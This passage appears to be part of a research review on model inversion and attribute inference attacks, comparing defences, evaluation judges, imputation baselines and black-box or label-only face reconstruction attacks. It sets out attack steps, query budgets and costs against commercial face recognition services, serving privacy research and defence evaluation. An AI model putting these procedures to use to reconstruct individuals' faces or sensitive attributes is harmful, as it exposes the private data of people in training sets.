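The problem can return quickly, as it did with MixUp, a common training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Zhang and colleagues recommend MixUp as a defence that avoids overconfidence, and found that it cut attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.93% to 10.93%. But they ran the attacks with their original settings and did not adapt them to MixUp. A month earlier, Smith and colleagues had raised attack accuracy against a MixUp model from 48.8% to 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues blended the photographs much more heavily, so their version may hold up better. Until someone runs an adaptive attack on it, the 10.93% shows only how well one unadapted attack works.

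### What the second judge adds

The robust judge gives lower scores to nearly all the pictures in the table, as expected if some of them succeed because of invisible patterns. The undefended model's score under the standard attack falls from 82.3% to 46.3%. This is a different kind of evidence against the usual judge, but on CelebA the robust judge scored the undefended model higher than the usual judge did (51.8% against 45.9%).

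It also supports the case for adaptive attacks. Even with a judge that depends less on adversarial patterns, the score for NegLS rises from 6.9% to 47.6%, and for Trap-MID from 23.2% to 65.5%, so the gains are unlikely to come only from better adversarial patterns. FaceNet, a face recognition network that measures how far apart two faces are, gives a similar result. The distance from the NegLS reconstructions to the nearest private photograph of the target fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as for the undefended model under the standard attack (0.806).

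The bottom row of the table, for a target model with adversarial training, is harder to interpret. Switching from the usual judge to the robust one raised the score on the same pictures from 43.0% to 90.1%. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual judge misses visible facial structure, though they treat neither judge as ground truth. The high score may instead reflect shared errors, since the robust judge and the target have a training method in common as well as a data set, and may share blind spots. FaceNet distances give little support to the high score. These reconstructions are at a distance of 0.849 from the private photographs, slightly farther than the undefended model's, which the robust judge scored at 46.3%.

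### Adversarial robustness and leakage

If defences such as MID and BiDO don't lower scores by removing information about the training data, they may do so by changing the kind of features a model uses, as Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) propose in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. Some features, such as the shape of a nose, are visible and survive small changes to the picture. Others, called non-robust features, predict the label just as well, but people can't see them and a tiny change can reverse them. A model that relies on non-robust features can recognise a person without holding much that would help an attacker reconstruct their face.

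Torp and colleagues began by testing the older explanation. They measured how strongly BiDO's internal features depended on the input photographs, using its designers' own measure, and found that BiDO had not reduced that dependence. When they retuned BiDO to lower this measure from 73.7 to 2.2 in the first layer they examined, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. In another experiment, they deleted about 98% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The attack still scored 59.2%, close to the 63.4% for an ordinary model of similar accuracy.

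They also shuffled the names on the training photographs, so that the network could only memorise them. It memorised 99.6% of them, and the attack failed. The researchers conclude that memorisation does not drive leakage, but the experiment can't support so broad a claim. After shuffling, each class contains photographs of many different people, so a class representative doesn't correspond to any one person. A different kind of attack may still have been able to recover individual photographs from the network.

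The evidence for their own explanation comes from robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a model still labels correctly after an adversary has altered every pixel by up to a small amount ε. They fitted a regression to 18 models, either undefended or protected by MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

logit(leakage) = β₀ + β₁·(ordinary accuracy) + β₂·A(0.0025) + β₃·A(0.0005) + β₄·A(0.00001)

Here A(ε) is the robust accuracy at that ε, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. The logit keeps the predictions between 0% and 100%. The regression fit the data closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952 out of a maximum of 1. Less robust models leaked less. Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing once the regression included robust accuracy.

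A correlation across 18 models with four predictors is weak evidence on its own, so the researchers also ran a randomized experiment. They devised a training method, AT-AT, that teaches a network to use non-robust features, and applied it to five randomly chosen networks out of ten. Attack accuracy was 84% for the untreated networks and 6.5% for the treated ones. Smith and colleagues later failed to break AT-AT on FaceScrub with their adaptive attacks, and attack accuracy stayed at 5.8%. The drawback of AT-AT is that imperceptible changes to a photograph can make the model name the wrong person.

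Torp and colleagues thought that their rule would not cover defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients, such as NegLS and Trap-MID. With the published coefficients, the rule did predict other models poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. Smith and colleagues then refitted it on 16 models of the original four kinds and used it to predict 32 models of other kinds. The pseudo-R² on these held-out models was 0.598 with the standard attack and the usual judge, 0.655 with the best attack, and 0.740 with the best attack and the robust judge.

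This suggests that some of the exceptions were failures of the attack. But part of the improvement may come from the robust judge, which gives high scores to models with adversarial training, the models that the rule predicted would leak most. The step from 0.598 to 0.655 doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller. Even the predictions with the highest pseudo-R² are typically off by about 16 percentage points, so a developer could use robust accuracy as a warning sign but not as a measurement of leakage.

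The link applies to features that a model learns in training, and less to robustness that an operator adds to the outputs afterwards. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes a scheme in which the released prediction stays the same for every input in a small neighbourhood of the query, so an attacker who probes the service with slightly different pictures gets no signal to follow. This can hinder an attacker who sees only the released predictions, but it does not protect against one who has the model's weights.

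### Do the two findings conflict?

Ho and colleagues write that earlier work overestimated the threat, while Smith and colleagues write that standard tests underestimate the leakage. Both can be right because they are estimating different things. Ho and colleagues estimate the share of a given attack's pictures that look like the target, which the usual judge overstates. Smith and colleagues estimate how much a model would reveal to the best available attacker, which a standard attack can understate whichever judge is used.

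The evidence suggests that published success rates overstate what leaks from an undefended face classifier under the standard attack, by a factor of about three in the ResNet-18 set-up. For models defended with NegLS or Trap-MID on FaceScrub, it suggests that published rates understate the leakage, since both the robust judge and FaceNet show large gains once the attack is adapted to the defense. We don't know how large those gains would look to a person.

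The error rates that Ho and colleagues measured can't be used to correct the adaptive score for NegLS. On a NegLS network similar to the one in the table, they found that the evaluation model accepted 30.65% of the good likenesses and 14.90% of the bad ones under the standard attack. At those rates, no mixture of good and bad pictures could score above 30.65%, but the adaptive attack scored 69.2%. On an undefended ResNet-152, the rates were 90.88% and 85.09%, so any mixture would score at least 85.09%, which is well above the adaptive score. The adaptive pictures fit neither pattern, so it is impossible to tell from their score alone how many are good likenesses.

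The choice of judge also changes which defence looks best. Under the standard attack, the success rate measured by the evaluation model was 34.17% against TL-DMI and 43.47% against RoLSS, a defence that removes shortcut connections late in the network. With Gemini as the judge, the order reversed, with 25.09% for TL-DMI and 19.46% for RoLSS. The rate for the undefended network was 28.68% with Gemini, so TL-DMI had prevented very few recognisable reconstructions. Most of its apparent benefit came from reducing the number of pictures that the evaluation model wrongly counted as successes.

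These comparisons all used standard attacks. Smith and colleagues scored their adaptive reconstructions only with the two classifiers and FaceNet, not with people or a vision-language model. Studies of some other defences did use human judges, but asked them a different question. *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024) describes a study of TL-DMI in which participants saw a real photograph and chose which of two reconstructions, one from each of two defended models, was closer to it. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024) reports a similar comparison for MIDRE. Choosing the closer reconstruction can rank two defences against one attack, but that reconstruction may still look nothing like the person.

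No test has yet shown how much of the rise from 10.5% to 69.2% comes from recognisable faces, but one would be cheap. Ho and colleagues spent about $21 to have Gemini evaluate 71,880 reconstructions. Researchers could ask Gemini the same questions about the adaptive pictures and also show a few hundred of them to people.

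## How much of a reconstruction did the attacker already know?

Even when a reconstruction looks like the target, the attacker may have been able to guess much of it without the model. A fair measure of leakage therefore compares the attack with the best guess someone could make from the same prior knowledge alone. This comparison is easiest to follow for attributes, where each guess is either right or wrong.

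### An attack that is right 91% of the time

In an invented example, a clinic trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom smoke. An attacker who knows everything about the patients except whether they smoke uses the model to guess, and is right for 910 of them. Someone who answers "non-smoker" every time is right for 900, so the attacker's advantage is only (0.91 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.1.

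The 91% accuracy also doesn't show who is harmed. An attacker could reach it by naming ten patients as smokers and being right about all of them, which would expose ten people. An attacker could also reach it by naming 90 patients, of whom 50 smoke and 40 don't, in which case each accusation is little better than a coin toss.

Always guessing the most common answer is a weak baseline because it ignores what the attacker knows. The attacker could collect records of other people, learn how smoking varies with age and occupation, and guess from that. Statisticians call filling in a missing value from known ones imputation. If imputation is also right for 910 patients, the attack's 91% accuracy is not evidence that the model leaked anything. And if the attack does equally well on people whose records the clinic never used, the patients in the training data are no more exposed than people outside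 it.

### The warfarin dispute

The warfarin attack of 2014 predicted patients' VKORC1 variants up to 22 percentage points more accurately than guessing the most common variant. The objection to calling this a privacy breach is that the attack mostly exploited a medical fact. The gene affects the dose, so anyone who understands the relationship can work backwards from a patient's dose. A patient who had refused to contribute data would have been almost as exposed, since the attack was only 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others.

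Jayaraman and Evans (2022) point out in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that Fredrikson and colleagues' attack weights each candidate value by its frequency in the whole population. This treats the patient's attributes as independent of each other, though attributes are often correlated. If a variant is more common in one racial group than another, an attacker who knows the patient's race can use the frequency in that group, and doesn't need a model to do so. Guessing the most common value was therefore probably too weak a baseline, and imputation may account for some of the 22 points.

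Jayaraman and Evans also describe the disagreement about what counts as a privacy harm. The computer scientist Frank McSherry has argued that learning about a population is just science, even when it allows inferences about individuals. Graham Cormode, also a computer scientist, sees a privacy risk whenever a model allows a more accurate guess about a person, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. McSherry's position concerns what a patient loses by taking part, which for warfarin was about 3 points. Cormode's concerns what an attacker gains from having the model, which was at most 22 points and may have been much less.

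### Imputation against attack

Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with attribute inference to measure what attackers gain from a model. They used 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals and 1,676,013 records from the US census. They drew 50,000 records from each dataset and trained a small neural network for each. The hospital network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and the census network predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000.

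The attacker knew all but one attribute of 10,000 people in the training data. The attacker had to name the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data (28% of patients) or Asian in the census data (6% of people). The attacker also had complete records of 50, 500 or 5,000 other people and trained a separate neural network on them to predict the missing attribute.

In the black-box attack, the attacker fills in "Hispanic", submits the record and notes the model's confidence in the procedure the patient actually had. In the white-box attack, the attacker runs the auxiliary records through the network, finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates most with being Hispanic, and averages their activity for each target. In the combined attacks, a decision tree merges the attack's score with the imputed probability. The table gives the percentage of the 100 named people who had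 the attribute.

| Method | Hospital: 5,000 records | 500 | 50 | Census: 5,000 records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Black-box attack | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Black-box and imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| White-box attack | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| White-box and imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

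On its own, the black-box attack did no better than picking people at random. With 5,000 auxiliary records, neither kind of access gave the attacker a clear gain over imputation. But the white-box attack helped when the attacker had few records, or records from unrepresentative hospitals. With 5,000 records from the 266 smallest hospitals, where only 19% of patients were Hispanic, imputation was right for 44 of the 100 people, and the better combined white-box attack was right for 52.

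The size of the white-box gain is uncertain because the imputation was sometimes poor. With 50 hospital records it did worse than random selection, and in the census data it did worse with 500 records than with 50. A neural network is an odd choice for so few examples, and a simpler statistical method might have narrowed the gap. But imputation would have to improve a great deal to match the white-box attack's 82% with 500 census records.

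A well-informed attacker can still learn about particular people from the weights. Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients whom imputation gave less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic but the white-box attack scored above 0.9. Each run found about 76 such patients, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. When the researchers removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the network, about 23 remained just as easy to identify. Training with differential privacy (at an epsilon of 1) didn't help either. The white-box attack on that network was right for 49 of 100 people in the training data and 48 of 100 outside it. The network had learned a pattern about the population, so individuals could not have protected themselves by withholding their records.

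*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) argues that such comparisons still understate the threat because they average over everyone. Its attacker has only black-box access and no auxiliary records. The attacker submits each record twice, for example once as "married" and once as "single", and compares the model's confidence. The difference tends to be larger in groups where marital status is closely tied to income, so the attacker can rank groups by this difference and guess only about the most exposed.

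Kabir and colleagues resampled the training data to strengthen the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the model's output. Attacks that queried the model generally improved as the correlation grew, while imputation did poorly at high correlations. This is partly a result of the design, because the imputing attacker's records kept the original correlation. An attacker with records from the resampled population would also have seen the stronger correlation. Kabir and colleagues reply that real attackers rarely hold data that match so well. If so, the right baseline depends on which records an attacker could plausibly get, and researchers should test several possibilities, as Jayaraman and Evans did.

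### What the generator supplies

In attacks on images, the generator takes the place of the auxiliary records. Some of the faces it produces will resemble the target by chance, even if the attacker never uses the target model. Ho and colleagues used Gemini, a vision-language model, to judge likenesses, and on FaceScrub it wrongly matched a stranger's photograph to the target 4.41% of the time. That rate is a rough baseline for chance resemblance. An attacker may already know the target's sex, rough age and skin tone, so a fairer baseline would use strangers who share those traits, and would probably be higher.

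*Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) describes a black-box attack that is more accurate when the private dataset contains fewer people. Its explanation is that, with few people to tell apart, the attacker can easily find public photographs that already score highly for each name. If a classifier judged the results, such a photograph would count as a success even though it shows somebody else.

In Ho and colleagues' tests, much depended on the generator's source. PLG-MI, one of the attacks they tested, labels public photographs with the target model's predictions and trains a generator to draw a face for a chosen label. LOMMA changes the loss and adds models so that the search fits the target model's quirks less closely. MetFaces is a collection of faces from artworks.

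| Attack | Private photographs | Generator's source | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by the usual evaluation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 73.73% | 98.73% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 48.47% | 88.67% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA, other people | 79.93% | 90.13% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | FFHQ | 55.27% | 63.07% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 34.46% | 95.85% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 1.56% | 72.50% |

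Training the generator on FFHQ instead of CelebA reduced successes by about a third, even though both generators produce realistic faces. When the generator was trained on artworks, Gemini accepted its reconstructions less often than photographs of strangers, so they show no sign of a likeness. The usual evaluation model still accepted nearly three quarters of these reconstructions.

These drops don't measure how much of the original success came from the generator. The target model was the same in each pair of rows, so its weights held the same information. A poor generator may be unable to produce a face that the weights would otherwise have helped the attacker find. A low score with such a generator is therefore weak evidence of privacy.

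Whether the generator and the private photographs share a source also affects tests of defences. In *Trap-MID* (2024), PLG-MI with an FFHQ generator scored 89% against an undefended model but below 70% against MID and BiDO, two defences that are vulnerable when the source is shared. A developer who tested only with FFHQ would overrate both defences. The problem also occurs with handwritten digits, which *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) tries to rebuild from a network's intermediate results. At one deep layer, the reconstructions were still fairly good when the attacker had trained on digits from the same collection, but much worse after training on similar collections of handwritten characters.

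### The attack can go only where the generator goes

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues treat the pictures a generator can draw as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. The generator filters out any part of the target model's gradient that doesn't run along this surface. Peng and colleagues measure how much remains with an alignment score:

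‖P*g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

Here *g* is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and P*g* is its projection onto the directions in which the generator can move. A score of 1 means the attacker can follow the whole gradient. A random direction scores about √(*k*/*d*), where *k* is the length of the latent vector and *d* is the number of values in the picture. For a StyleGAN generator with 512 latent numbers and a picture of 150,528 values, this is 0.058, so the projection keeps only about 0.3% of the direction's squared length.

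Peng and colleagues' scores for ordinary classifiers were barely higher than those for random directions. Yet the target model's confidence rose steadily during the attack, so the small usable part was enough to steer the search. The generator determines which faces are possible, and the attacker uses the target model to choose among them. The score doesn't show how much of the resulting likeness came from that choice, because a small movement in the right direction may be all the attack needs.

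One experiment retrained a face classifier so that its gradients lay closer to the surface of natural images, to test whether this alignment affects leakage. As the alignment score on the training photographs rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, even though the classifier became worse at identifying people. At a score of 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 69.7%, perhaps because the classifier had lost too much of its own accuracy. The initial rise in attack accuracy is small and comes from one attack run per model, scored by the usual kind of evaluation model.

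The improved attack gives more practical evidence. At every step, it averages the gradient over 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the image, which cancels much of the part that points toward images the generator can't produce. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, this raised the Plug & Play attack's accuracy from 81.5% to 93.8%.

Gradient averaging also recovered some of the accuracy lost to a mismatched generator. When Peng and colleagues attacked a CelebA classifier with a version of GMI, the attack's accuracy was 94.1% with a CelebA generator and 73.1% with an FFHQ one. Averaging the gradients raised the second figure to 81.3% without better auxiliary data. Part of the apparent protection from mismatch therefore came from a weakness in the search. Averaging did not help KEDMI, which stayed at about 26% with FFHQ, so an attacker can't count on it.

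### What the weights reveal without a prior

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, ask what an attacker could recover with no prior at all. They study the attack on the weights of two-class networks that Wen and colleagues review. Under the idealised training it assumes, the weights end up satisfying

θ = Σ λᵢ ∇[*y*ᵢ Φ(θ; *x*ᵢ)]

where θ is the list of weights, *x*ᵢ is a training record, *y*ᵢ is its label (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output, and λᵢ is a number, zero or greater, that measures how much the record contributes. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the weights. The attacker knows θ and looks for records and contributions that make the equation true.

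The equation has solutions other than the real training set. For example, a record *x* with contribution λ can be replaced with two invented records, *x* + *v* and *x* − *v*, each with contribution λ/2. As long as both keep the same label and activate the same neurons as *x*, the *v* terms cancel and the sum doesn't change. An attacker who has only the equation can't tell the invented records from the real one.

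For two-layer networks, Refael and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist, and that they can be arbitrarily far from the real data if the training records don't span the whole input space. That condition always holds when a collection has fewer photographs than each photograph has values. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so many private collections would meet it. In experiments on synthetic data and small colour photographs, the reconstructions were further from the real records the less the attacker knew about the range of possible values.

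The paper's title claims more than its theorem proves. The proof covers one attack with its prior term removed, but a real attacker always knows something, even if only that photographs contain smooth surfaces and edges. The equation also rules out many candidates. An attacker who knows both what faces look like and the model's weights could identify a record that neither kind of knowledge would identify alone. In that case, the model has leaked information even though the attack needed a prior.

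Some of the prior can come from the target model. DeepInversion, an attack described in Wen and colleagues' *SoK*, uses no auxiliary data. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the network's internal features during training. DeepInversion penalises reconstructions whose features have different statistics. An attacker without the model wouldn't have these statistics, so a fair test should count what they contribute as leakage.

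### Good priors are getting cheaper

Attackers have been able to download suitable face generators for years. Newer attacks instead use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) explains that such a model is awkward to steer because it usually predicts the noise in a picture, while the target model needs to score the clean picture. The attack in that paper uses one network to predict the noise and another to predict the clean picture, and applies the extra constraints to the second.

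Other attacks avoid training a generator. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes DiffMI, which reuses a ready-made diffusion model of celebrity faces, although it starts from a stored face embedding instead of a class label. Changing the type of generator doesn't remove the need for public photographs that resemble the private ones. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that all the methods it compared, including its own diffusion attack, did worse when the two sets of photographs differed more.

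With a general-purpose generator, an attacker may not need a matching collection of photographs. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), the attacker replaces the auxiliary data with realistic pictures of each class generated by Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, or with texts generated by GPT-4. For a classifier of everyday objects, the attacker needs to know little more than the class names.

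How much class names help an attacker who uses a text-to-image model depends on what the names mean. "Truck" is a useful prompt, but "employee 17" contains no information about a face. If the generator was trained on pictures from the web, it may be able to produce a celebrity's face from the name without any information from the target model. Researchers who attack celebrity classifiers with such generators should therefore check what the name alone produces.

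A stronger generator also makes pictures more convincing without making them more accurate. It fills in skin texture, teeth and hair whether or not the target model holds any information about them. Realism scores can therefore improve while the attacker learns nothing more about the person.

### Which baselines should a test report?

Few attack studies report how often an apparent success is false. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) does, for attacks on classifiers trained on only ten images. The true-positive rate was 44.3% and the false-positive rate 2.2% for handwritten digits, compared with 36.2% and 11.1% for small colour photographs. The true-positive rate was therefore about 20 times the false-positive rate for digits but only about 3 times for photographs, so an apparent success is much stronger evidence with digits.

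The table lists baselines that would separate the attacker's prior knowledge from the model's contribution. Most need no new kind of attack.

| Baseline | For attributes | For faces | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | Always give the commonest value | Score random faces from the generator with the same judge | How often luck succeeds |
| Informed guess | Impute from the attacker's own records, using the best method available | Generate faces that fit what the attacker knows, such as age, sex or a famous name | What the attacker can do without the model |
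| Selection only | Not needed | Take the public photograph that the target model scores highest for the name | Whether the search does more than find a lookalike |
| People outside the training data | Run the attack on them too | Retrain the model with someone else's photographs under the target's label, attack that label, and compare the result with the original target | What people lose by being in the training data |
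| Worse auxiliary data | Use fewer records, or records from other places | Use a generator from another source | How far the result depends on a good match |

Retraining a model for each target would take a lot of compute, so researchers could do it for a small random sample of people. For faces, they could use a check that needs no retraining and ask the judge whether each reconstruction looks like other people in the private dataset. If the reconstructions match those people about as often as they match their targets, the attack has produced generic faces.

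## How much access to the model does an attacker need?

An attacker doesn't need the model's weights. In laboratory tests, attackers who see only the model's scores, or only its predicted label, have often produced faces that an evaluation model assigns to the right person. Without the gradient, these attackers have to query the model repeatedly to work out how to change a picture. The attack that uses the fewest queries needs about a thousand per person, and most others need tens of thousands.

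### Weights without a usable gradient

Even an attacker who has the weights may have no usable gradient if the model is quantized. Quantizing a model means rounding its weights and internal values to a few bits so that it runs on a phone or another small device. Rounding makes the model's output change in steps, and between steps the gradient is zero. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried the white-box attack PLG-MI on two palmprint classifiers quantized to 8 bits. The gradient was zero for one, and the software could not compute it for the other.

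This failure doesn't show that the models were private. An attacker could replace the staircase with a smooth slope when computing gradients, a trick that Liu and Zhu use to tune quantized models. Attackers could also run a gradient-free method on their own copy of the model, with no limit on queries.

### Searching with scores

An attacker who sees the model's scores can tell which of two faces is closer to the target. The black-box version of MIRROR, a 2022 attack, uses a genetic algorithm that keeps the latent vectors whose faces score highest, varies them and repeats.

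Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their attack, RLB-MI, trains a network called the agent to propose a latent vector *a*. The attacker mixes *a* with a random vector *s* to get *s*′ = α*s* + (1 − α)*a*, generates a face from *s*′ and another from *a*, and has the target model score both. The reward is

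2 log P(*y* | *s*′) + 2 log P(*y* | *a*) + 8 log max(ε, P(*y* | *s*′) − P(rival | *s*′))

Here *y* is the person under attack, the rival is whichever other name scores highest, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined. The large weight on the last term favours faces that the model clearly distinguishes from everyone else's. Training takes 40,000 rounds of two queries each, or 80,000 queries in total. The main experiments set α to 0, which makes the two faces identical, so an attacker could halve the queries by scoring each face once. *PPO-MI* (2025) reports a more query-efficient attack that uses a different learning algorithm.

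Some services return only the few highest scores. RLB-MI's reward uses only the target's score and the highest score among the other people, so a short list should be enough once the target appears on it. Until then, the attacker has no target score to guide the search and must keep trying random faces.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, saved queries by doing most of the search on a surrogate, a local model trained to imitate the target's answers. Their attack, SMILE, works in four steps:

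1. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target model and records the score vectors.
2. The attacker takes a ready-made face recognition model, trained on a different dataset, and retrains its last layers to reproduce those scores.
3. The attacker runs a white-box attack on this surrogate, which costs no queries.
4. The attacker uses the resulting face as a starting point and improves it with 1,000 queries to the real model, without gradients.

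The attacker can reuse the first two steps for every later victim, but the generated faces are spread unevenly across names. Li and colleagues sent 20,000 faces to a model trained to recognize 8,631 people, and about two thirds of those people never ranked first for any face. Full score vectors partly compensate, because they give every person a score for every face. SMILE also gives more weight to faces whose top-scoring name seldom ranks in the top ten for other faces.

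The surrogate was a poor copy of the target model, but it still provided a useful starting point. After 2,500 answers, one version recognized 9% of the private photographs, compared with 97% for the target model.

### Searching with labels alone

An attacker with label-only access sees only whether the model gives a face the right name. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a direction to search in by looking for places where the label changes. They assumed that a person's most typical face lies in the region of latent vectors that get that person's name, far from the boundary with other names.

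Their attack, BREP-MI, generates random faces until one gets the target's name. It then tests 32 points on a small sphere around that face's latent vector *z* and computes

(1/*N*) Σ Φ(*z* + *R***u**ₙ) **u**ₙ

where *N* is 32, *R* is the sphere's radius, and **u**ₙ is the direction from the centre to the *n*th point. Φ is −1 if the point gets another name and 0 if it gets the target's. The sum therefore points away from the other names, and the attacker moves *z* that way. Once all 32 points get the target's name, the attacker enlarges the sphere by 30% and starts again.

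Kahla and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, this direction approaches the true gradient as the radius grows. For a deep network, the estimate gets worse again beyond some radius. In one experiment, attack accuracy rose from 23% at the smallest radius to 80% at a radius of 12.55, then fell to 70% at the next radius. The attacker has no photographs of the target to use in deciding when to stop increasing the radius.

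In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) trained a surrogate model using only the target model's labels. Their attack, LOKT, trains a generator and a classifier together. The generator tries to draw a face for a given name, the target model labels the result, and the classifier learns from that label. The classifier's feedback helps the generator draw faces for names that would get hardly any examples if the target model only labelled public photographs. The same white-box attack reached 6% accuracy on a surrogate trained on labelled public photographs and 42% on the LOKT surrogate. A stronger attack on several surrogates reached 94%.

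An attacker can use a surrogate model's confidence in place of the target's, even if the surrogate was trained only on labels. Nguyen and colleagues explain that networks learn general patterns before exceptions, so the faces the surrogate learns quickly tend to be typical ones, to which the target also assigns high confidence.

A third label-only method shows how prior knowledge can replace access. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) add random noise to photographs from the target class and count how often the label changes. From this error rate μ and the noise level σ, they estimate the distance to the decision boundary as −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is here the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. They convert the distance into a confidence score and train a network to turn scores back into pictures. The attack needs very little output from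 the model, which is the only sense in which it fits their description of it as the attack that needs the least information. In their face example, the attacker already has profile photographs of the people and wants to know what they look like from the front.

### Queries, time and money

The first four rows of the table come from one comparison, which attacked a model trained to recognize 8,631 people, using a generator trained on FFHQ portraits. The historical rows come from an easier test, with 1,000 people from CelebA and a generator trained on other people from the same collection. An evaluation model scored the results in every row.

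| Attack | Access | Queries per identity | Attack accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | Weights | About 20,000, run locally | 98% | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| SMILE | Scores | About 1,050 | 69% to 74% | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 80,000 | 63% | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| MIRROR | Scores | 22,000 | 45% | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| RLB-MI | Scores | 80,000 | 79% | Han and colleagues, 2023 (history) |
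| BREP-MI | Label | 10,000 to 16,000, or about 60,000 | 76% | Kahla and colleagues, 2022 (history) |
| LOKT | Label | About 42,000 | 94% | Nguyen and colleagues, 2023 (history) |

The figures for SMILE and MIRROR spread the initial queries over 50 victims. BREP-MI has two figures because its paper reports 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, while Nguyen and colleagues counted 17.98 million for a whole experiment. If that experiment attacked the same 300 people, it used about 60,000 queries per person. The stopping rule may explain much of the gap, since BREP-MI stops only after 1,000 rounds without progress, which take 32,000 queries.

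LOKT's figure of 42,000 queries per person also assumes 300 targets. The attack uses 12.66 million queries to build its surrogate models, regardless of the number of targets, and none after that. BREP-MI uses 60,000 queries per person, so it needs fewer queries in total when there are fewer than about 210 targets.

Li and colleagues put the price of a commercial face recognition service at $0.001 or more per call. At that price, and with an assumed limit of one query per second, reconstructing one person would require the following.

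| Attack | Queries for one person | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 3,500 | $3.50 | 58 minutes |
| BREP-MI | 60,000 | $60 | 17 hours |
| RLB-MI | 80,000 | $80 | 22 hours |
| LOKT | 12.66 million | $12,660 | 147 days |

The price of queries alone would therefore stop few attackers. A strict query limit is a bigger obstacle, but it is much less effective against an attack that needs few queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, RLB-MI would take 80 days and SMILE would take under four.

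### Published weights and guarded interfaces

Li and colleagues tested SMILE on face recognition models that they treated as black boxes, but anyone can download these models, so a real attacker would use the weights directly.

A company that keeps the weights on its server can return only a label, which rules out RLB-MI and SMILE in their published form. Kahla and colleagues note that Google's image service limits queries per minute and that other services may ban users who send unusually many. The company can also check its logs for attacks, because a search aimed at one person sends long runs of similar faces. SMILE would be harder to spot at first, since its first 2,500 faces are random. Attackers would use different methods against interfaces that return embeddings and against federated learning, which exposes gradients.

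A service with thousands of names has some protection against label-only attacks. BREP-MI can't start until the model gives a random face the target's name, and for most of the 8,631 people in the test by Li and colleagues, this didn't happen within 20,000 tries. Some people were much more exposed than others. When the researchers ranked people by how many of 2,500 generated faces got their name, 47 people were in the top 300 with both of the generators they tried, compared with about ten expected by chance. An attacker who doesn't mind whose face they recover can focus on these people.

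### Does less access mean less leakage?

Label-only attacks have sometimes outperformed white-box ones. In tests by Kahla and colleagues, the label-only attack BREP-MI scored 76% on CelebA, compared with 32% for GMI, which uses the model's weights. BREP-MI also did better than KEDMI, a stronger white-box attack, on a dataset of 50 people, but the scores of 66% and 62% differ by only two people.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, read off the labels and carry out a label-only attack. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best label-only attack. A published white-box attack that does worse, as in these results, is a weak attack rather than evidence that labels reveal more than weights do. Kahla and colleagues suggest that GMI gets stuck on isolated images that happen to score well, while BREP-MI and KEDMI search for a neighbourhood of good images.

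The gap returns against a stronger white-box attack, as the 98% for Plug & Play shows, and defences widen it. On a small network, Plug & Play scored 94% and SMILE 22% when the defence was BiDO, and 94% and 14% when it was MID. Li and colleagues kept SMILE's settings fixed, so a better-adapted black-box attack might close some of the gap. An attacker who sees exact scores should be able to use one adaptation, the rescaling that undid overconfident defences such as NegLS. It needs only the raw scores, and the logarithms of the published scores differ from these only by a constant. Rounding the published scores would make this harder.

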